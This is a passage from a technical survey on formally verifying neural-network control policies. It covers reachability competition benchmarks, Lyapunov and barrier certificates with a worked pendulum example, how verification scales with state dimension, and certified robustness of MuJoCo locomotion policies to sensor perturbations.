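| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | not stated | 20 | stay in a box | undecided | 67 s | 40 min | undecided |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | not stated | 20 | stay in a smaller box | refuted | refuted | refuted | undecided |
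| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | 423 s | 129 s | undecided | undecided |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | the same | 2.0 s | 21 s | 5.2 s | 405 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | obey a speed limit that depends on distance | undecided | – | undecided | undecided |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not stated | 500 | almost at rest from 8 s to 10 s | 241 s, smaller start set | – | – | undecided |
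| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | keep a safe distance | 3.1 s | 2.5 s | 0.6 s | 27 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | avoid a region | 3.4 s | 3.5 s | 5.7 s | undecided |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | reach a target altitude | 30 s | 58 min | undecided | undecided |
| Airplane | 12 | not stated | 20 | stay within limits on position and angles | refuted | refuted | refuted | refuted |

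*CROWN-Reach also has an undecided result for a task listed only as "Balancing", which may be cart-pole.*

In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot can follow each piece of advice with any of several accelerations, and the property as written covers all of them. The tools in the table checked a simpler version in which the pilot follows a fixed rule. When the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, they proved two of the four starting climb rates safe and the other two unsafe. CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV also checked the case where the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, and found only one of the four safe.

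A single trajectory that violates a property is enough to refute it, so JuliaReach needed less than five seconds to refute the property for the 12-variable airplane. It started from the highest value in each dimension, and the airplane left its limits within seven control steps. CORA searches for violating trajectories by random simulation, then encloses the one it finds in a reachable set because a simulation alone can contain numerical errors.

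In immrax's model, the network reacts to the state continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and this changed the result on the single pendulum. The other four tools proved the property, but immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum takes too long to reach the required range. How the controller samples the state is therefore part of the dynamics, and a proof that idealises it may not apply to the real machine.

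Verdicts changed very little between years. In 2025, the returning tools verified one more instance than in 2024, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 verdicts as essentially unchanged. NNV didn't take part in 2026. The biggest improvement came from a rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model code, which cut its double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. CORA took 33 seconds on the quadrotor and 227 seconds on cart-pole, again with the smaller start set.

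### What makes a benchmark hard

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a benchmark is to verify. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in about half a minute, but no tool has verified the four-variable docking task from its full set of starting states.

The quadrotor result is an advance on the six-variable drone that Schilling and colleagues verified with a decision tree. The quadrotor's equations include the rotation of the body, with products of sines, cosines and velocities. But only six of its 12 variables vary at the start. The three position coordinates and three velocities each start between −0.4 and 0.4, while all the angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero.

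Results on the quadrotor also depend heavily on the tool. CROWN-Reach split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting states within ±0.004, which make up 10⁻¹² of the full set's volume. One running time from one tool is therefore a poor measure of how hard the problem is.

Docking looks easier on paper, since the spacecraft's own equations are linear. The network is one of the larger ones, though, and the starts cover a square 36 metres wide, with velocities up to 0.28 metres per second in either direction along each axis. The property limits the speed v at distance d from the other spacecraft:

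v ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054d.

The difficulty must have causes beyond the one both reports give, which is that this is the only nonlinear property in the competition. CORA's reachable set grows so large over the 40 seconds that the tool would fail to prove most linear properties too. The benchmark also leaves very little room for error. At the nearest starting corner, 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is 0.396, so overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to lose the proof at the first step. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, their tool verified the task in four seconds.

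The width of the start set also explains much of the difficulty in verifying the double pendulum. Each of its four variables starts anywhere in a range 0.3 wide, which is 17° for the angles. CROWN-Reach split this set into 225 pieces and JuliaReach into 72. Attitude control has six variables, but each starts in a range only 0.01 wide, and three of the tools in the table verified it in under six seconds.

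Cart-pole has the longest *horizon*. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which makes 500 control steps, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that these frequent steps make the tools' errors accumulate, as they do for the boxes around the rotating square. CORA succeeded only after its developers cut each side of the start set to 40% of its length, leaving 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the volume.

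CORA's cart-pole proof still goes well beyond those by König and colleagues, which covered fewer than 200 steps and only required the pole to stay up. It covers 500 steps, and from the eighth second onwards the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CORA's reduced start set has about a tenth of the volume of Gymnasium's and its equations for the cart are simpler. The controller also helps, because it has to bring the system to rest from every start and so pulls trajectories together.

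In the navigation task, a simple wheeled robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal. The benchmark isolates the effect of the controller by providing two networks of the same size for the same equations of motion, initial states and property to verify. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other on sets of states, so that each update took account of a whole region around a state. CORA verified the standard network in 423 seconds, after repeatedly splitting the set of initial states, and the set-trained network in two seconds.

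The set-trained network was also easier to verify with tools other than CORA. CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the set-trained one, and proofs with JuliaReach, NNV and immrax were reported only for the set-trained one. These results matter because researchers who build CORA also developed this form of set-based training, which might have favoured their own tool.

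### Training policies that are easier to verify

Two networks can behave almost identically and still differ greatly in how tightly a tool can bound their outputs. For example, 10 ReLU(x) − 9 ReLU(x) always equals ReLU(x), but if a verifier bounds the two terms separately, the range it computes is 19 times as wide as the true range. Ordinary training does not discourage such combinations.

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, put the verifier inside the training loop to deal with this. At each training step, CROWN computes a box around the reachable states for every time step up to the horizon. The limits of these boxes are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to improve the boxes directly. One part of the training loss is the total volume of the boxes,

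L = Σₜ Πᵢ (upperᵢ(t) − lowerᵢ(t)),

where i runs over the state variables. Other parts draw the boxes towards a goal and away from obstacles. There is no separate reward from the environment.

Chaudhury and colleagues trained two policies for a unicycle, one with a weight of 4 on this volume term and the other with 0.05. The two policies behaved almost the same in sampled trajectories. The boxes were much tighter for the policy with the larger weight, so a fast verifier could produce useful bounds for it. The other policy would have needed a slower and more precise method.

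They also added a term that rewards boxes for staying in the same place late in the run. In one unicycle experiment, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22. This makes the step-22 box an inductive invariant, so the proof covers every later step, with no time limit.

Their largest example was a quadrotor with six state variables. The network set the acceleration in each direction, and the equations included drag and a weak coupling between the three directions. Starting anywhere in a box one unit wide along each position axis, the quadrotor reached its goal in 20 steps, and the reachable boxes avoided both obstacles.

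This is strong evidence that the way a policy is trained can matter as much as the verifier. But the training terms are only penalties, so a policy can finish training without satisfying its property, and a final check is still necessary. The method also has to compute differentiable bounds through the dynamics at every training step. A unicycle's dynamics involve only a few sines and cosines. For a hopper, the bounds would have to pass through MuJoCo's contact solver many times per episode and stay tight enough for the gradients to be useful. Bounds on an untrained policy could be very loose over a long horizon, so training might have to start with short horizons.

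### How far the benchmarks are from MuJoCo

Participants choose the competition's benchmarks together in an online forum, so they aren't a random sample of control problems. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the compromises may favour some tools. Developers also tune their settings for each benchmark, including how finely to divide the set of starting states. The times therefore show what experts can achieve on a familiar problem, rather than how long a new one would take.

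Many of the controllers also differ from policies for MuJoCo tasks in how they were trained. In at least six of the 12 benchmarks, including both pendulums and the airplane, the network learned to imitate an existing controller or example data. The reports identify reinforcement learning as the training method only for docking and navigation. The docking controller remains unverified, and the standard navigation controller was one of the slowest to verify. Two cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning may produce policies that are harder to verify than the typical ARCH controller.

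Network size is a smaller concern. The benchmark networks have at most a thousand units, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 6 outputs. These input and output counts are far below the humanoid's but close to the half-cheetah's 17 inputs and 6 torques. Two layers of 64 or 256 units, as in the navigation and docking benchmarks, are also common for MuJoCo policies.

The horizon and the start set are harder to match. A full hopper episode has 1,000 control steps, twice as many as cart-pole and 20 times as many as the quadrotor. The hopper's starts vary in all 12 state variables, so cutting each range in half would give 4,096 pieces. But each range is only 0.01 wide, as in the attitude-control benchmark, so a tool might not have to split the starts before the first landing.

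None of the 12 benchmarks involves physical contact. The navigation obstacle is only a region of the plane that the robot must stay out of, and the docking task covers only the approach, before the two spacecraft touch. The competition therefore provides no evidence on whether these tools could handle a foot landing on the ground.

Some of the methods would need changes before anyone could try them on MuJoCo's hopper. POLAR-Express assumes that a small change in the state never makes its rate of change jump. A contact force that switches on suddenly when a foot lands breaks this assumption. Flow*, which CROWN-Reach uses to follow the differential equations, can analyse hybrid systems, whose equations switch at defined boundaries. However, it would need separate equations for each of the hopper's contact patterns.

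## How far certificate functions scale with dimension

The tools in the ARCH competition follow a set of states from one control step to the next, so a longer horizon takes more time and usually reduces precision. A certificate function avoids this by assigning a number to every state. The proof consists of checking an inequality about that number throughout a region, and if the inequality holds, the conclusion holds for unlimited time. Bastani and colleagues proved stability for cart-pole this way, using a quadratic certificate and a sum-of-squares check.

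Newer methods use neural networks as certificates. Networks can fit regions with more complicated shapes and don't need polynomial dynamics. They are still hard to scale because the region has as many dimensions as the state.

### The Lyapunov and barrier conditions

In continuous time, the closed loop is ṡ = f(s, π(s)), where ṡ is the rate at which the state changes. A Lyapunov function V for a goal state s* satisfies

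V(s*) = 0, V(s) > 0 at every other state, and ∇V(s) · f(s, π(s)) ≤ −κV(s)

for some κ > 0. The product on the left of the last inequality is V̇, the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. For a system that moves in steps, the matching condition is V(f(s, π(s))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s). If the condition holds in a region that trajectories can't leave, every trajectory that starts there converges to s*. The usual choice of region is a level set, meaning all states with V(s) ≤ c, because a trajectory can't cross its edge while V is falling.

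A barrier function h is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every failed state. It also satisfies

∇h(s) · f(s, π(s)) ≥ −αh(s) wherever h(s) ≥ 0,

for some α > 0. So h may fall, but more and more slowly as it gets close to zero, and it never becomes negative. For example, a frictionless pendulum keeps its energy forever, so "c minus the energy" is a barrier function for it, although the pendulum never comes to rest.

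### A worked example

Take a pendulum balanced upright, with angle θ in radians and angular velocity ω. In units that make the constants equal to 1, its equations are

θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = sin θ + u,

and the policy applies the torque u = −2θ − ω.

A natural first guess, V = θ² + ω², fails because it does not always decrease. Its rate of change is −2ω² + 2ω(sin θ − θ), which is zero whenever ω = 0, for example when the pendulum stops for an instant at θ = 0.5.

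Adding a cross term fixes this. Let V = θ² + θω + ω². Since |θω| is at most (θ² + ω²)/2, V is at least (θ² + ω²)/2 and therefore positive away from the goal. Its rate of change is

V̇ = −V + (θ + 2ω)(sin θ − θ).

The second term comes from the nonlinearity. Because sin θ − θ has the opposite sign to θ, the part θ(sin θ − θ) is never positive and can only help. The size of sin θ − θ is at most |θ|³/6, so for |θ| ≤ 1 the other part satisfies

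2ω(sin θ − θ) ≤ |ω||θ|³/3 ≤ |ω||θ|/3 ≤ (θ² + ω²)/6 ≤ V/3.

Therefore V̇ ≤ −⅔V whenever |θ| ≤ 1.

The last step is to find a level set inside that range. For a fixed θ, V is smallest at ω = −θ/2, where it equals ¾θ², so every state with V ≤ 0.75 has |θ| ≤ 1. These states form an ellipse, and a pendulum that starts in it stays in it and converges to upright. The ellipse fills 68% of the square in which θ and ω are both between −1 and 1. No certificate could cover the whole square, because a pendulum at θ = 1 and ω = 1 immediately leaves the square.

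The same calculation also gives a barrier function. If failure means |θ| > 1, then h = 0.75 − V is negative at every failed state and never decreases while the state is inside the ellipse.

### Proposing and repairing a certificate

With networks for π and V, nobody can find the right cross term by inspection. Most methods use a loop instead:

1. Train a policy network and a certificate network together, often starting from a classical linear controller.
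2. Use gradient descent to search for states that violate the inequality.
3. Add those states to the training data and adjust the weights.
4. When the search stops finding violations, pass both networks to a verifier, which may prove the inequality, find another violation or run out of time.

The pendulum example went through this loop once by hand, with θ = 0.5 and ω = 0 as the violation.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one such verifier, notes that the loop usually needs a carefully chosen starting point and may still produce networks that are hard to verify. An alternative is to train on the verifier's own bounds, as Chaudhury and colleagues did with reachable sets. The tutorial reports that, on a planar quadrotor, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify.

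Near the goal, both V and V̇ approach zero, so even a tiny error in the bounds can make the check fail. Verifiers therefore leave out a small set around the goal and check the inequality only where c₁ ≤ V(s) ≤ c₂. This makes the guarantee slightly weaker, because every trajectory from the larger set enters the small one and stays there but may not settle exactly at the goal.

### Branch and bound

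The verifier α,β-CROWN combines CROWN's bound propagation with branch and bound. To prove F(s) > 0 on a box, it computes a linear function that lies below F and finds its lowest value, which is always at a corner. If that value is positive, the inequality holds on the whole box. Otherwise, the verifier cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each half. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at a time. Since a level set is not a box, the user encloses it in one and uses the verifier to show that each state in the box either satisfies the inequality or lies outside the level set.

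Cutting works because the bounds are tighter on smaller boxes. The rate V̇ is a sum of products, one for each state variable, and products are hard to bound with linear functions. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the standard linear lower bounds on xy equal −1 at the centre, where the true value is 0. If x and y lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the error at the centre is 0.01.

The problem is the number of boxes, for which *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) derives worst-case counts. A simple case shows where these counts come from. Suppose that F is at least 0.01 everywhere in a cube with sides of length 1, and that its slope is at most 1. The crudest method evaluates F at the middle of a small box and subtracts the most that F could fall on the way to a corner. This works only if the corner is no more than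 0.01 away. In n dimensions, the corners of a cubic box with side w are w√n/2 from the middle, so w can be at most 0.02/√n, and the proof needs (50√n)ⁿ boxes.

A better method also uses the slope of F at the middle of each cube. The remaining error then depends on the square of the distance from the middle to a corner. If the second derivative is at most 1, the corner can be 0.1 from the middle, and (5√n)ⁿ cubes are enough.

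| State variables | Cubes, using the value at the middle | Cubes, using the value and the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| 8 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| 12 | 7 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁴¹ | 8 × 10²³ |

Real verifiers need far fewer boxes than this because they split boxes only where the inequality is close to failing, but the number of boxes still grows with dimension.

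### Zubov training: proofs up to six variables

One reason certificates cover small regions is poor training data, because in higher dimensions almost all random samples fall outside the region of attraction. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use a result by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov to find the region's edge. With the goal at zero, one version of his function is

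W(s) = tanh( a ∫₀^∞ ‖s(t)‖ᵖ dt ),

where s(t) is the trajectory that starts at s, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up how far the system is from the goal, and for how long. If the system never converges, the integral is infinite and W equals 1. The region of attraction is therefore exactly the set where W is below 1.

The first training stage fits a network to this function, using samples from inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and enlarges the training box whenever converging trajectories leave it. The second stage is the loop that finds and repairs violations.

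Li and colleagues then separate three kinds of evidence. Formal verification proves the inequality everywhere in the region, gradient search looks for violations, and sampling checks that random trajectories converge. On cart-pole, networks from the first stage alone passed the sampling test in every run, but gradient search also found violations in every run, so a policy can pass simulation tests even when its certificate is wrong.

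The evidence they could get became weaker as the systems grew:

- With two state variables, the verifier completed its proofs in about 4 seconds or less.
- For cart-pole, with four variables, the proof took 76,443 seconds, or about 21 hours.
- On three systems with six variables, gradient search found no violations, but a full proof was out of reach. For one of them, a planar quadrotor, the verifier proved in 58 hours that trajectories never leave the set V ≤ 0.2.
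- For a quadrotor with 12 variables, gradient search kept finding violations even after long retraining. More than a million sampled trajectories all converged.

The six-variable proof saves work by checking only a thin shell, where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. If V is falling throughout the shell, no trajectory can leave the set it encloses. This is enough to prove a safety property, provided the set contains no failed states, but it does not show that the quadrotor reaches its goal.

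The violations on the 12-variable system are states where V fails to decrease, so V does not prove that trajectories converge. The violations don't show that the policy is bad either, because a trajectory can pass through such a state and still converge.

Li and colleagues blame the bounds on the products in V̇, which are too loose in higher dimensions. Their regions are also unusually large. On cart-pole, the average volume was about 306, more than 330 times that of the best earlier method they tested.

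### Barrier functions: larger networks, small systems

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends bound propagation to the gradient of a network, which the barrier condition depends on. The method combines the gradient bounds with linear bounds on the dynamics and checks the condition on simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) instead of boxes. If the bounds on a simplex are too loose, the verifier splits it across its longest edge.

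A simplex has few corners to check. In 18 dimensions it has 19, compared with 262,144 for a box. But a standard way of dividing a box into simplices produces n! of them in n dimensions, which is 24 for cart-pole and about 6 × 10¹⁵ for the half-cheetah, before any refinement.

On two of six benchmarks, the method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas, took 635 and 1,820 seconds on the same networks. On two others, dReal timed out. Verifying the largest certificate network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds. The slowest benchmark, probably cart-pole, took 36 minutes and required just over three million regions, on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory.

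Vertovec and colleagues name two bottlenecks, the size of the network and the number of state variables, and their progress is mainly on the first. Their condition is also not about a learned policy. For systems with a control input, it requires only that some allowed action keeps h from falling too fast:

maxᵤ ∇h(s) · f(s, u) ≥ −αh(s).

This proves that a safe action always exists. To make a learned policy safe, one would have to either override any action that breaks the inequality or verify the original condition with π(s) in place of u.

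### Lipschitz networks: eight variables

Wei and colleagues give the largest complete stability proof among these experiments, for a robot arm with eight state variables. They use Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. This is a mild restriction on a Lyapunov function V, since multiplying V by a positive constant doesn't affect whether it is valid. The fixed limit makes it possible to compute bounds on the network's second and third derivatives, and these bounds reduce the number of boxes.

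The certificates also allow for disturbances. If a disturbance d of size at most ε(s) enters the equations through a matrix G, the condition becomes

∇V · f(s, π(s)) + ‖∇V · G‖ ε(s) < 0

everywhere outside a small ball around the goal. The system then ends up in a small set near the goal instead of converging exactly.

The table gives the time to check this condition on a powerful graphics card, for certificate networks with two layers.

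| System | State variables | Time | Share of the box covered by the verified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 72% |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s | 62% |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 1.3 s | 40% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 13 s | 5.4% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.4 min | – |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h | – |

*A dash means that the paper's comparison of region sizes leaves the system out.*

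All four training runs on each system ended in a proof. Checking that V is positive took nine seconds for the arm, so nearly all the time goes into the inequality that involves the dynamics. In the same tests, dReal did not finish this check on the arm within 12 hours. α,β-CROWN completed it only for the pendulum, hit numerical errors on the next four systems, and stopped with an internal error on the arm.

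Cart-pole took 13 seconds with the Lipschitz method and 21 hours with Zubov training, but the proofs cover very different regions. The Lipschitz proof covers a volume of about 0.48, which is 5.4% of a box that allows angles up to 23°, while the Zubov proof covers a volume of 306. The comparison is rough because the experiments also use different networks and perhaps different cart-pole constants. Still, the work needed to verify cart-pole can vary greatly with how much of the state space the proof covers.

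| Method | Largest system with a proof | State variables | What the proof shows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubov training (Li and colleagues) | cart-pole | 4 | reaches a small set around the goal | 21 h |
| Zubov training, thin shell only | planar quadrotor | 6 | never leaves a set | 58 h |
| Barrier functions (Vertovec and colleagues) | cart-pole | probably 4 | a safe action always exists | probably 36 min |
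| Lipschitz networks (Wei and colleagues) | SCARA arm | 8 | reaches a small set around the goal despite disturbances | 9.5 h |

Going from cart-pole to the arm added four variables and multiplied the time by about 2,600, or roughly sevenfold per variable. At that rate, the hopper, with 11 variables excluding distance travelled, would take about five months, and the half-cheetah, with 17, about 50,000 years. Training that makes a model five times faster to verify would offset less than one extra variable. These extrapolations are crude because the systems differ in more than size, and they ignore contact.

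### Contraction metrics and random disturbances

A contraction metric certifies that trajectories approach each other. It measures the distance between two nearby states, s and s + δ, with a matrix M(s) that can vary from place to place. If Δ is the difference between the two states one step later, and s′ is where s goes, the condition is

√(Δᵀ M(s′) Δ) ≤ ρ √(δᵀ M(s) δ), with ρ < 1.

The version in Li and colleagues' tutorial only requires the dynamics to be continuous, so it allows kinks such as those of a ReLU policy. But the verifier has to search over s and δ together, which doubles the number of variables to 8 for cart-pole and 36 for the half-cheetah. The check also needs a region already proven invariant. The tutorial gives no run times for it.

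For systems with random disturbances, a certificate only has to be non-increasing on average. Suppose a certificate B is never negative, is at least 1 in every failed state, and has an expected value at the next step no larger than its present value. If B starts at 0.01, the probability of ever failing is at most 1%, however long the system runs. Vertovec and colleagues note that earlier work applied linear bound propagation to barrier functions for discrete-time stochastic systems. Taking the expected value weakens the guarantee and adds a calculation over all possible disturbances at each state, but it doesn't reduce the number of state dimensions, so the exponential growth remains.

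### Ways round the limit

Wei and colleagues call scaling to very high dimensions a fundamental challenge, because the computation needed for branch and bound grows quickly with the number of state variables. They propose reducing the dimension, using the decentralised structure of systems, and tightening the bounds.

Splitting a system into parts has by far the largest possible payoff. In the cube calculation with slopes, 18 variables need about 8 × 10²³ cubes, but two separate systems with nine variables each need about 8 × 10¹⁰ in total. The catch is that each part has to treat the other as a disturbance. Let a and b be the deviations of the two parts, with

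a(t+1) ≤ 0.8a(t) + k·b(t) and b(t+1) ≤ 0.8b(t) + k·a(t).

If the coupling k is 0.1, the larger deviation shrinks by at least 10% per step and the separate proofs combine into one, but if k is 0.3, the bound grows by 10% per step and can't show that the deviation shrinks. Vehicles in a fleet that rarely interact may be coupled weakly enough for this method. The legs of a running robot push on the same torso, so their coupling is probably too strong to split the proof this simply.

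More evidence supports derivative bounds, including the proof for the arm. Using slopes halves the exponent in the worst-case box count, and using second derivatives as well cuts it to about a third of its original value. Each box then takes longer to check, but the added time grows only polynomially with dimension. The improvement depends on smoothness, though. Wei and colleagues assume that the dynamics have continuous second derivatives, and a foot hitting the ground breaks this assumption.

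Tighter linear bounds help even without such assumptions, but they mostly reduce the number of cuts by some factor. At the rate above, even a thousandfold reduction would allow only three or four more variables.

### Why running needs a different certificate

All the stability proofs in this section are about systems that come to rest. They don't apply to a steady gait, because V would have to decrease throughout each stride and still return to its starting value at the end.

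Contraction metrics don't suit locomotion either, because they require two robots at different points of the same gait to synchronise. A certificate of orbital stability would allow for differences in timing, but building one requires finding the gait first, and a learned policy doesn't come with a formula for it.

A barrier function avoids this problem because it does not require the robot to settle, which makes it the more natural certificate for "never falls". For a hopper, h would have to be negative whenever the torso is too low or too tilted. A single h would also have to satisfy the barrier inequality in flight, at landing and during push-off, over 11 variables if the distance travelled is left out.

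Landing also makes the inequality harder to check. The continuous-time condition uses the rate of change of h, which can jump when the foot touches the ground. The step-by-step version,

h(f(s, π(s))) ≥ (1 − α)h(s), with 0 < α ≤ 1,

needs no derivatives, but f then includes MuJoCo's contact solver. α,β-CROWN can bound any formula built from operations it supports, such as sums, products, sines and ReLUs. In principle, one could write out a fixed number of solver sweeps in these terms. The hopper runs four simulator steps for every action, so the formula would be long, and the bounds would loosen at each operation.

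## What has been proved about policies for MuJoCo tasks

Four searches of arXiv, where most papers in this field appear, found no proof that covers both the learned policy and the contact dynamics for any MuJoCo locomotion task. The searches did not include quadruped robots, the wider web or the news, so such a proof may still exist.

Existing results are all partial. Some cover the policy but not the dynamics, and others replace the dynamics with a learned model. A third group proves safety only for the policy combined with a second controller that can overrule it.

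### A two-link walker

Those searches found only one closed-loop result for a legged robot, and it concerns a much simpler machine. *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability* (Xia, Choi and colleagues, 2024) computes regions of attraction for the gaits of a simulated walker made of two rigid links. The walker pivots on one foot, and its state consists of two angles and two angular velocities, so it has four state variables, as cart-pole does. Unlike cart-pole's, its equations switch every time the swinging foot lands.

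Xia and colleagues used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, with a neural network instead of the usual grid. This gave them a region for each gait and a controller that looks one step ahead to keep the walker inside the current gait's region. So closed-loop analysis can handle a foot landing, at least when the robot is small and its equations are short.

The guarantee is weaker than a proof because the network only approximates the solution. The controller also comes from the reachability calculation, whereas a typical hopper policy is trained on reward without that analysis.

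### How far an action can move

Local robustness needs no model of contact, so researchers could study it on MuJoCo policies early on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, trained policies for the hopper, the humanoid and Walker2d, a two-legged relative of the hopper. They assumed that an adversary can shift every entry of the observation by up to ε, while the robot's true state stays the same. One version of their training works as follows:

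1. Take an observation s from a recent run and draw a box around it that extends ε in each direction.
2. Use bound propagation to limit how far the action can move from π(s) anywhere in the box.
3. Add this limit to the training loss, so that training makes it smaller.

For a finished policy, the same calculation certifies that, at a single observation s, no sensor error up to ε can change the action by more than δ. The certificate doesn't cover the next observation or how the robot moves in response to the action.

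Zhang and colleagues report rewards under attacks, which search for the most damaging sensor errors. An attack shows that the worst case is at least this bad, but it doesn't prove a limit on how bad it can get, as a certificate would. On the humanoid, an ordinary policy scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. A policy trained with bound propagation scored 6,401 without an attack and 4,690 under the strongest. On the hopper, the same training raised the attacked score from 734 to 1,224, which is still a third of the score without an attack.

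Zhang and colleagues also replaced the guaranteed bounds in step 2 with a gradient search for bad observations. Policies trained this way scored higher under attack on all three robots, including 6,074 on the humanoid. The guaranteed bounds are looser than the true worst case, and training against them seems to reduce performance somewhat.

Their results on Atari Pong show that a policy can withstand attacks even when its robustness can't be proved. One of their policies got the maximum score of 21 in every game, with or without an attack. Yet there was no action that the verifier could guarantee would stay the same under attack.

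A bound on actions does imply a bound on reward, but a very loose one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the most reward an adversary can take away is at most

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · Rₘₐₓ · D,

where Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward for one step and γ is the factor by which future rewards are discounted. D is the largest change that the sensor errors can make to the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the bound is about 19,800 Rₘₐₓ D. If rewards are never negative, the policy can't earn more than 100 Rₘₐₓ in total, so the theorem says nothing unless D is below about 0.005. For a policy that adds normally distributed noise to a single torque, moving the average torque by 1.3% of the noise's standard deviation is enough to exceed that.

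Everett and Lütjens (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the bounds while the policy is running. Their policy has a network that estimates the future reward of each action. For each action, the method computes the lowest estimate over all true states that could have produced the sensor reading, and it takes the action whose lowest estimate is highest. If the estimates for "left" range from 4 to 10 and those for "right" from 6 to 7, it goes right. They tested this on avoiding pedestrians, a classic control task and Atari Pong. The guarantee is about the network's estimates, which may be wrong, and because the method compares every action, it doesn't apply directly to continuous torques.

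### Reward over a whole episode, without a model

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a way to certify whole episodes instead of single steps. The method adds random noise to each observation before the policy sees it. If the noise is much larger than the adversary's changes, the noisy observations have nearly the same distribution in an attacked episode as in a normal one, so the total reward can't change much.

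For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the guarantee has a simple form. Let p be the probability that an episode without an attack earns at least some reward c. Under any attack of total size B, the probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p = 0.99 and B = σ, the guaranteed probability is about 0.91, and if B = 2σ it is about 0.63. B is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the whole episode. An adversary that spreads B = σ evenly over 1,000 steps can therefore change each observation by only about 0.03σ.

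Later work has extended these certificates to other kinds of attack and other measures of reward. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives lower bounds on average reward, including when an adversary can replace a limited number of actions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) gives lower bounds on an exponential measure of reward that can put more weight on bad episodes.

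The argument never uses the dynamics, so it would apply to MuJoCo's own contact code over a full 1,000-step episode, which no other kind of certificate described here does. The dynamics affect the result only through p, which has to be estimated by running episodes. The result is therefore a statistical statement about randomly drawn starts, and it covers a policy that acts on deliberately blurred observations. It limits how much harm sensor errors can do, but it doesn't show that the policy works without them, because p itself could be low.

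### Reward bounds on a learned model of the robot

The most direct attempt on the MuJoCo robots is CAROL, a method that Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, tested on the hopper, Walker2d, the half-cheetah and the ant. They regard the attacks covered by policy smoothing as weaker than the ones they wanted to defend against, and they follow the robot from step to step instead. Because MuJoCo's code is hard to bound, CAROL trains a neural network to predict the next state and uses this network as the dynamics. The certificate is computed like this:

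1. Draw a starting state at random.
2. Put a box around it that contains every observation the adversary could show the policy.
3. Pass the box through the policy to bound the action, and pass the state and action through the learned model to bound the next state and the reward.
4. Widen the new state box by ε_E, a measured limit on the model's error, and repeat for T steps.
5. Add up the lowest possible reward at each step, and average the totals over many starts.

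Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has one state variable. The next state and the reward both equal s + a, and the policy sets a = s. (Their version also has random noise, which averages out.) Starting from s = 1, the policy earns 2 and then 4, for a total of 6. Suppose the adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5. The first action then lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the next state lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The second observation and action lie between 1 and 3. The two rewards are at least 1.5 and 2.5, so the total is certified to be at least 4.

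During training, CAROL adds the gap between normal and certified reward to the loss, so the policy learns to keep the boxes small. Policies trained with this term had higher certified reward on the MuJoCo tasks than policies trained by the same algorithm without it. CAROL also reduced the drop in reward under attack. The ordinary ant policy's reward fell from 4,052 to 406, while CAROL's fell from 5,697 to 5,362.

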